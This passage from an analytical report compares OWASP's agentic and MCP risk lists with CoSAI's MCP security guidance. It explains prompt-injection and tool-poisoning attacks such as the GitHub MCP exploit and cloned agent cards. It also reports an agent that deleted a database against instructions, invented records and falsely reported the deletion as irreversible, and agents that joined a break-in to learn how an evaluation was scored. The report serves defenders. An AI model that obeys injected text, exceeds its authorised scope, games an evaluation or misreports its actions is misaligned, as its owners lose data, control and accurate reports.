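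Chris Hughes (2025), a member of the review board, summarises OWASP's recommended defences in his newsletter *Resilient Cyber*. They include containment, continuous checks, records of where each component came from, and pinning, which means keeping a component at a reviewed version. Pinning would have protected a postmark-mcp user who stayed on an early version. It protects less when the MCP server runs on someone else's computer, because the operator can change the program or its tool descriptions without issuing a new package. The agent's owner then needs to store the approved descriptions and block any tool whose description changes.

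ASI04 covers risks ranging from a backdoored library to a misleading sentence in a tool description. This breadth makes the entry less useful for choosing defences, because a malware scanner may catch a backdoor in code but miss a misleading sentence in ordinary English. The entry works better as a reminder of everything an agent trusts.

### ASI07: messages between agents

ASI07 applies when exchanges between agents "lack proper authentication, integrity, or semantic validation". As under T16, authentication verifies the sender and integrity checks detect tampering. Semantic validation checks whether the content makes sense and fits the task.

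The fake agent in Sotiropoulos's slides exploits discovery, the step in which A2A agents find one another. The attacker copies a real agent's descriptor, called an agent card, and registers the copy as a new peer. Other agents accept it and send it coordination messages, which the attacker can read or change before passing them on. Signing the original card helps because the attacker must change the address in it to receive the traffic, and that change breaks the signature. But the other agents must require a signature and know whose key to expect, or the attacker can sign a new card with their own key.

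In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine message in which one agent delegates a task to another, then sends it again later. The signature is still valid because the message has not changed. OWASP therefore recommends unique session identifiers and timestamps, which let the receiver reject a message it has already processed or one that arrives too late. It also recommends pinning the allowed protocol versions so that an attacker cannot make two agents use an older, weaker one.

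Most of these are ordinary network defences that work against impostors and eavesdroppers. There is no comparable standard way to validate a message's meaning. A receiving agent can check that an amount is below a limit or that a supplier is on an approved list, but it cannot reliably tell whether a plausible paragraph from an authenticated partner is true.

ASI04 and ASI07 can both apply to agent cards. Sotiropoulos lists A2A cards and agents among the outside components under ASI04, but his example for ASI07 is a cloned descriptor. A tampered MCP response fits more clearly under ASI04, because an MCP server is normally a tool provider and does not have to be an agent.

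### The GitHub MCP exploit

The GitHub MCP exploit closely resembles the malicious bug report described earlier. Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated it in May 2025 using GitHub's own MCP server, which worked as designed. The user's agent held a credential that covered both public and private repositories. The attacker posted an issue with hidden instructions in a public repository. When the user asked the agent to look through the open issues, the agent followed those instructions and published information from the private repositories in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one.

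The agent had all three properties of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Meta turned this into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", which Help Net Security also describes. An agent may have any two of the properties without supervision, but a person must be involved if it has all three.

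OWASP files the exploit under ASI04. At least three other entries describe parts of it, and each leads to a different defence.

| Entry | What it describes in the exploit | Defence it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | The issue changed the agent's task from reviewing issues to copying private data | Check planned actions against the user's request |
| ASI02 | The agent combined permitted reading and writing tools into a leak | Block public posts once the agent has read private data |
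| ASI03 | The agent used the owner's authority to serve a stranger | Issue a credential for the public repository only |
| ASI04 | Hostile text reached the agent through an outside tool connection | Treat the tool's output as untrusted |

The ASI03 defence, the same narrow credential as in the bug-report example, is the simplest and probably the strongest. The usual supply-chain checks would have helped little, because the server came from the expected company and pinning its version would have preserved the behaviour that the attack used. A team that took the ASI04 label literally could spend its time vetting GitHub's software and leave the broad credential in place.

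The label is defensible if "supply chain" includes data. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's data supply chain, including text injected into its context, from attacks on its tool supply chain. On that reading, the issue was contaminated data that the server only delivered. But OWASP's examples for ASI04 mostly involve tools and other components. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that fits better, in which a malicious MCP package hid commands in its own descriptor and made an assistant leak private repository data. Vetting the package could have stopped that attack.

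### Why OWASP files the same incidents differently

In 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into the code repository of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt instructed the agent to wipe the user's system to "a near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published it in version 1.84.0, which reached thousands of developers, but the prompt did not work as intended. OWASP's taxonomy classifies the incident under supply chain, but the launch post for the Top 10, published at the same time, classifies it under tool misuse.

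Both labels are accurate because the attacker got in through the supply chain and wanted the agent to misuse its tools. TechRepublic describes the risks as a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures and finally to misplaced human trust. Some incidents will fit several labels on any list of such risks.

The taxonomy's supply-chain label for the Replit incident is harder to defend and looks like a mistake. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible. Help Net Security states that there was no attacker. The launch post lists the incident under rogue agents, and no chain of causes connects the two labels.

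Even ASI10 fits Replit imperfectly. OWASP's definition, as Hughes quotes it, begins with "malicious or compromised AI agents", and the Replit agent was apparently neither. Sotiropoulos's slides use a wider description that includes agents whose behaviour drifts or becomes misaligned. The July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face also needs that wider description. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how an evaluation was scored. The agents clearly exceeded their authorised scope, but that motive does not make them "compromised", which usually means that an outsider has taken control.

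EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data without the victim clicking anything, has three labels in OWASP's incident tracker (ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06) but only ASI01 in the launch post. OWASP's documents don't appear to contain a rule for choosing the main label, so two analysts could count the same incidents and produce different rankings. This matters little for finding weak points in one system, but it is a real defect for statistics. Death certificates offer a workable model for incidents with several causes. A doctor records the sequence of conditions that led to a death, and coding rules then select one underlying cause for the statistics. OWASP's tracker already does something like the first step by assigning several labels to an incident.

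### Prompt injection in six of the ten categories

Help Net Security took the postmark-mcp and LiteLLM cases from OWASP's review, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The edition published a year earlier catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition ties nearly every category of agentic risk to published software flaws, vendors' advisories or breach reports. This considerably strengthens the evidence behind the list.

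OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the Top 10's categories, according to Help Net Security. That is a count of categories rather than a share of incidents, so it doesn't directly support the article's headline about "most" failures in production. Injection can fall under several categories because it is a method, while many of the entries describe what an attacker achieves with it or which part of the system fails. A defence against injected text could therefore reduce several risks at once, and a team that treats the ten as separate problems may buy or build the same defence more than once.

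The mapping also makes it more plausible that sorting incidents by outcome lowered the prompt injection count behind the 2026 LLM list, but it cannot show by how much.

The new evidence comes disproportionately from coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects OWASP tracks. The five projects with the most security advisories are all coding agents or semi-autonomous frameworks. The workflow platform n8n has the most, with 57, followed by Anthropic's Claude Code with 22. Open projects with many users and active researchers tend to publish more advisories, so these counts don't reliably show which product is least safe. They also provide little information about agents in banks or hospitals, whose failures may never become public.

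### Using the list for assurance

A buyer cannot use the Top 10 to determine whether a supplier's agent is safe against the listed risks. The entries contain definitions, examples, attack scenarios and mitigations, but no test with a pass mark and no criteria for an auditor. "Strict tool scopes", one of the measures in Sotiropoulos's slides, could describe a credential for a single repository or one for a whole department. Two suppliers could both say they had addressed ASI03 and mean very different things.

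Besides its vulnerable sample agents, OWASP offers a practice application called FinBot, on which developers can try attacks. They learn what to look for, but succeeding against FinBot teaches them little about another company's agent. OWASP has also published a mapping between the Top 10 and AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI agents with requirements that an auditor can check. The assurance then comes from AIUC-1, and the value of that assurance depends on those requirements. At the launch, Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced an "Agentic Adoption Challenge" that would include certification, but they didn't say in their post what a company would have to demonstrate.

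Academic work doesn't fill the gap either. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* assesses OWASP's agentic guidance as a whole, and *The Agent Incident Registry* uses the Top 10's categories to sort failures. To measure the list's coverage properly, researchers would need to start with incidents that its contributors had not selected. Several people would classify each incident independently, and the researchers would report how often they agreed and how many incidents fit no category. The disagreements over Replit and the GitHub exploit suggest that the list might do worse on agreement than on coverage.

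Commercial interests are another concern. Four companies became sponsors of the wider OWASP GenAI Security Project in September 2026, and the project's announcement included praise from some of them. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches features of its Prisma AIRS product to five of the entries. At the launch, OWASP (2025) published an endorsement in which the security company HUMAN promoted its own product for governing agents. Vendors do see many attacks, and the review board also included people from public institutions. But the list makes it easy for vendors to market their features, and matching a product to an entry is not evidence that the product stops the attack.

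Supporters can cite the adoption of OWASP's agentic work. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and AWS refer to it or build it into products, and that an NVIDIA safety framework draws heavily on it. They wrote this on the day the Top 10 came out, and were describing the use of an earlier taxonomy and a threat modelling guide. Later uses of the Top 10 itself include the AI governance framework of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, which refers to six of the entries. Adoption is good evidence that people find the vocabulary useful, but it doesn't show whether their agents are any safer.

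The Agent Control Standard, which its developers donated to OWASP in September 2026, comes closer to something a buyer could test. It defines hooks, which are points in an agent's run where the platform must let outside software inspect or control the next step. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* says companies can write policies once, use them across agent frameworks and enforce them while the agent runs. In the GitHub case, a policy could have blocked the pull request because the agent had just read private data. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* describes three layers in the standard: Instrument for enforcing policies, Trace for recording what the agent did, and Inspect for keeping an inventory of its parts.

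The standard is still at version 0.1, released on 27 May 2026, and its developers plan to add enforcement over MCP and A2A in a later version. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same initials and a similar purpose. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* explains that several of the standard's layers are optional, so a supplier claiming to support it would need to specify which ones. BriefGlance names Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros of the vendor Zenity among the standard's coordinators, and Bargury also sat on the Top 10's review board. An open specification allows outsiders to check whether a hook works, but they would still have to judge whether the policy behind it is strict enough, because neither the standard's hooks nor the Top 10's entries set a threshold.

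## Guidance on MCP from CoSAI and OWASP

OWASP's lists for LLM applications and agents cover MCP as one source of risk among many, while the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) devoted a paper to the protocol. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) analyses the June and November 2025 versions of MCP for people who build MCP servers or connect to them.

CoSAI launched in 2024, and its sponsors include Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). Anthropic, which created MCP, is also a sponsor. Ian Molloy of IBM and Sarah Novotny led the work with Raghu Yeluri of Intel and Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI. One of the paper's three editors works at Anthropic, and CoSAI says it is collaborating with Anthropic and the MCP maintainers. CoSAI therefore knows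 the protocol well, but it is also judging a sponsor's design. Its paper still calls MCP's "optimistic trust model" a fundamental architectural flaw.

### Thirty-four threats in twelve categories

CoSAI advertises "almost forty" threats, but its numbered list ends at 34. Most of the twelve categories name a missing control.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| T1 Authentication and identity | An attacker impersonates a legitimate client or agent |
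| T2 Access control | One customer reaches another's data on a shared server |
| T3 Input validation | A tool runs a system command hidden in its arguments |
| T4 Boundary between data and instructions | A tool description gives the model hostile instructions |
| T5 Data protection | Logs expose passwords or personal data |
| T6 Integrity checks | Someone changes a tool definition after its approval |
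| T7 Session and transport security | An attacker intercepts messages on the network |
| T8 Network isolation | A server meant for one computer accepts outside connections |
| T9 Trust and privilege design | A developer trusts the model to use an overly powerful tool safely |
| T10 Resource limits | An attacker runs up the victim's bill |
| T11 Supply chain and lifecycle | An abandoned server keeps running |
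| T12 Logging and monitoring | Nobody can trace an action to its source |

CoSAI classifies seven threats as specific to MCP: identity spoofing, tool poisoning, full schema poisoning, resource content poisoning, lookalike servers and tools, shadow servers (ones the organisation never approved), and overreliance on the model. Another eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, including prompt injection, privilege escalation and approval fatigue. The remaining 19 are conventional threats, such as stolen tokens and command injection.

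CoSAI's distinction between new and familiar threats is doubtful in places. Impersonation and lookalike package names are much older than MCP. Resource content poisoning is indirect prompt injection through hostile text in a document or database that a server retrieves. Yet CoSAI classifies it as new and prompt injection as adapted.

The tiers are also a poor guide to what to fix first. CoSAI cites three cases from 2025. A flaw in Asana's MCP server mixed data between as many as 1,000 organisations, a WordPress plugin left over 100,000 sites open to privilege escalation through MCP, and researchers used a support ticket to make a coding assistant expose private tables in a Supabase database. Only the Supabase case depended on a model misreading text, and the assistant's excessive database access made it worse.

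### Tool poisoning

CoSAI defines tool poisoning as malicious modification of the names, descriptions and settings that a server returns when a client requests its list of tools. For example, the description of a currency converter might include an instruction to cc an outside address on every email. Because the application loads every tool's description into the model's context, the model may follow that instruction when it uses a different server's email tool, even if it never calls the converter.

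In full schema poisoning, an attacker changes the structure of a tool's definition, for instance by adding a hidden parameter or a malicious default value. A filter that looks for suspicious sentences could miss this.

Under the MCP specification, developers should treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because the model has to read a tool's description to use it. CoSAI recommends filtering everything a server returns, including tool definitions, and using strict formats to separate instructions from data.

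Tests of 2025 products show that malicious MCP servers can carry out attacks in practice. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested malicious servers for twelve categories of attack on various combinations of applications and models. Every category proved workable, and existing scanners gave too little protection. *MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17 types of attack, and those launched from the server succeeded more than 75% of the time.

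### Tokens for an agent that acts for a user

An MCP server often has to act for a user on another service, such as a calendar. OAuth, the usual system for this, lets the user approve limited access without handing over a password. The server receives a token, a credential that services accept as evidence of that approval.

In "token passthrough", an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it unchanged. The receiving service's logs may then show the wrong source for a request, and a thief can use the MCP server to relay a stolen token. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids token passthrough. CoSAI recommends token exchange instead, in which the server presents the user's token to an authorization server and receives a new one for the next service. This leaves a record of both the user who made the request and the server that acted on it.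 CoSAI also recommends short token lifetimes and proof of possession, which makes a stolen token useless without the matching cryptographic key.

The confused deputy problem takes an OAuth-specific form in MCP. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. After a user approves that identity once, the browser keeps a cookie recording the approval. An attacker can then register a new client and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the resulting login code goes to the attacker. The MCP guidance therefore requires these servers to ask for consent separately for each client.

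These measures establish whose authority an agent is using, but not whether the user wanted a particular action. In the GitHub MCP exploit, the credential was genuine but too broad. Following CoSAI's advice to limit tokens to specific resources would have prevented that mistake.

### Untrusted MCP servers

A local MCP server typically runs with the user's privileges, so a hostile one can read files directly, without prompt injection. A remote server doesn't have this access, but it receives whatever the agent sends and can return text containing malicious instructions.

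Installation habits make both easier to exploit. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% contained instructions to run code straight from GitHub without checking its integrity.

CoSAI tells organisations to keep a list of approved servers, verify signatures, pin versions and search for shadow servers. It also recommends using a service's official server, such as the one GitHub runs. This guards against impostors, but the GitHub exploit worked through GitHub's official server. CoSAI requires a sandbox for local servers and warns that ordinary containers are not a strong security boundary.

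CoSAI says organisations must run MCP clients and servers in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect, so that the hardware can prove to a client which code is running. CoSAI acknowledges that this does not fix vulnerabilities in that code. A verified server can still return a malicious document. The requirement seems excessive for a developer's personal tools. Intel, where Yeluri works, sells one of the technologies CoSAI names.

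CoSAI's advice on tool design takes less work to follow and is probably more useful. A tool that runs one prepared database query is safer than a tool that runs any query the model writes. CoSAI also wants administrators to prevent users from turning off confirmation prompts, but it warns against relying on people who see too many prompts.

### What CoSAI found missing from the protocol

CoSAI promises recommendations for improving MCP but mostly describes gaps, and it drafts no changes to the specification. Authentication is optional in MCP. The protocol has no built-in roles or fine-grained permissions, no way to verify the integrity of servers and tool definitions, and no standard for checking where a server came from. It also sets no limits on resource use and has no standard audit log.

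MCP's maintainers have since removed sessions, which CoSAI had given as one reason the protocol needed its own threat model (Model Context Protocol, 2026, change log for the July release). A server that needs to remember something between requests now issues a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and the client sends it back. An attacker can no longer hijack a protocol session but may be able to reach another user's data by guessing a handle. To prevent this, each server's developer has to write a check of who owns the handle.

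The July release also requires clients to verify which authorization server issued a login response. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, says this prevents a class of attacks that confuse one login service with another. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* deprecates Roots, which CoSAI had listed among its controls for limiting file access. Anyone using the January paper therefore needs to check it against the current specification. MCP working groups are now responsible for addressing the gaps in server identity and provenance.

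### OWASP's MCP Top 10

OWASP's list for MCP overlaps heavily with CoSAI's. Vandana Verma Sehgal leads the OWASP project, according to *OWASP MCP Top 10* (Kumar, 2026). The last column of the table below gives the CoSAI categories closest to each OWASP entry.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| MCP01 Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure | Credentials leak from code, memory or logs | T1, T5 |
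| MCP02 Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep | Temporary or loose permissions grow over time | T2 |
| MCP03 Tool Poisoning | An attacker corrupts a tool or its output | T4 |
| MCP04 Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering | A compromised component changes the agent's behaviour | T6, T11 |
| MCP05 Command Injection & Execution | An agent builds and runs a command from untrusted input | T3 |
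| MCP06 Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads | The model obeys instructions in text it reads | T4 |
| MCP07 Insufficient Authentication & Authorization | A server or agent fails to check identity or access | T1, T2 |
| MCP08 Lack of Audit and Telemetry | Investigators cannot reconstruct events | T12 |
| MCP09 Shadow MCP Servers | Staff run servers outside security oversight | T11 |
| MCP10 Context Injection & Over-Sharing | Information from one task or user reaches another | T2, T5 |

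The list is unfinished. In late November 2026, OWASP still described it as a beta in pilot testing, the same stage as in May. In the project's introduction, OWASP also promises to cover risks such as "model misbinding" and "covert channel abuse", which have no entry among the ten. Rubinlake's *OWASP MCP Top 10* mentions audits that have already scored 271 and 101 MCP servers against the list's categories, and those scores may become hard to compare if OWASP changes the entries.

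CoSAI and OWASP use the term "tool poisoning" differently. CoSAI restricts it to a tool's definition and lists hostile content that the tool retrieves as a separate threat. OWASP also applies it to a tool's output, so a malicious reply could count under both MCP03 and MCP06. Figures for tool poisoning may therefore not be comparable if researchers used the term differently.

CoSAI covers several problems that have no entry in OWASP's list, including network exposure, approval fatigue and runaway costs. OWASP gives more prominence to information that leaks between one user's tasks or agents, which CoSAI mentions only in passing. Neither document discusses A2A, so a team that connects agents through it has to go back to T16 in OWASP's taxonomy and ASI07 in its agentic Top 10.

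The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026) gives developers more direct instructions on architecture, authentication, validation and deployment. Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP MCP Server* reports that the guide treats MCP servers as high-risk environments and, like CoSAI, rules out token passthrough. An earlier OWASP cheat sheet, *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025), covers MCP connections from the user's side.

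### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that MCP itself was at fault for a family of vulnerabilities. To use a local server, an application starts it by running a command from the application's configuration, then exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio). OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* criticises the official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries most developers build on, because they run any command they receive. An outsider who can change the configuration, through an exposed web page or an injected instruction, can therefore run any program.

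OX ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten vulnerable products, three of them already patched. It asked Anthropic to build a list of permitted commands into the SDKs, or to make the SDKs start only servers declared in a manifest, but Anthropic declined. OX reports that Anthropic considers the design a secure default and thinks developers are responsible for checking the input. However, the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected", according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

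The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* justifies that position on the grounds that a malicious local server can already execute code because the user has chosen to run it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". ARMO, another security vendor, accepts OX's research but objects that many other tools on a developer's machine also turn configuration into running code.

OX's findings weaken the case for one of its remedies, a list of permitted commands. Upsonic, one of the ten products, already had such a list, and attackers could bypass it through the arguments of a permitted command. This fits the counterargument VentureBeat describes, that filtering would either break stdio or move the attack to a lower layer.

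Even so, instructions to developers are probably not enough, since ten products had the same weakness. Safer SDK defaults could prevent at least the simplest mistakes, much as parameterized queries help prevent SQL injection. MCP's guidance requires applications with one-click installation to show the full command and ask for approval. That protects someone installing a server on a laptop, but not a web service that accepts configuration from strangers.

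CoSAI had recommended stdio for local servers three months earlier, because it stops a malicious website from reaching one through the user's browser. OX's findings are compatible with that advice, since they concern who controls the startup command. The sandbox CoSAI recommends alongside stdio would limit the damage from either kind of attack.

The number of vulnerable MCP systems is uncertain. OX estimates up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports about 640 active MCP servers confirmed by internet scans in July 2026, and cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints. These figures measure different things, and none counts the systems an attacker could take over. The set of active servers also changes quickly, with about 42% of those confirmed in one scan missing three days later.

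### How much MCP adds to the risk

People arguing about MCP's design often cite the statistic that attacks succeed 78.3% of the time when one of five connected servers is hostile. Kumar credits it to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, but it comes from Maloyan and Namiot.

They ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all old models by late 2026. The tests used up to five MCP servers. Four provided ordinary tools for files, code, databases and messaging, and the fifth was built to attack. For comparison, they also gave the models equivalent tools through direct function calls, without MCP. Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% with it. The success rate rose with each added server, from 47.8% with one to 78.3% with five.

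Maloyan and Namiot conclude that the fault is architectural, mainly because MCP does not isolate servers from one another. The comparison is valuable but doesn't fully establish the cause. Text from directly connected tools also mixes in the model's context, and differences in how the test applications presented that text might explain part of the gap. One of the weaknesses they tested involves Sampling, a feature that lets a server send its own prompts to the user's model. MCP's maintainers deprecated Sampling in July 2026.

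Maloyan and Namiot also designed an extension to MCP that cut the overall attack success rate to 12.4%. By default, it asks the user before data passes from one server to another. In a separate test, 31.7% of cross-server attacks still succeeded with that setting. The final results list a rate of 8.7% for these attacks, the same as when the researchers blocked the transfers completely. Complete blocking also reduced the share of tasks the agents finished from 94.2% to 61.8%, so the extension's protection may reduce task completion more than the 12.4% figure suggests.

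Research on MCP server code suggests that security flaws arise from how the protocol is deployed. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) examines open-source servers and finds that "protocol weaknesses" often accompany and enable other flaws. But its examples of these weaknesses include weak access control in individual projects, which their developers can fix without a new specification.

The evidence supports blaming both MCP's maintainers, who alone can change the SDKs' defaults or add a standard way to verify tool definitions, and the people deploying agents, who alone can narrow an agent's credentials. Neither group can remove prompt injection, which succeeded in about a quarter of the tests without MCP. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still succeeded with their extension in place to hostile text in content the agent had legitimately retrieved.

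### Agent identity and intent

CoSAI's MCP paper deferred a fuller treatment of identity, which the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) published in May as *Agentic Identity and Access Management*. It recommends giving each agent its own credentials, limiting them to the task and recording who delegated access to whom. This is relevant to A2A as well as MCP, because a task may pass through several agents before one of them acts on it. CoSAI overstates the case when it claims that no other control is reliable without such identities, since a sandbox limits an unidentified program just as well. Molloy himself warns that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful".

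The second May paper, *The Future of Agentic Security*, addresses that problem. CoSAI describes two questions as unsolved: how to authorize an agent according to its goal, and how to stop it from combining harmless pieces of information into a sensitive conclusion. It proposes temporary environments, credentials that change with the task, and software that detects and responds to suspicious agent behaviour. CoSAI says companies can extend their existing identity systems to cover agents, but that incremental improvements to existing security tools will not resolve either question.
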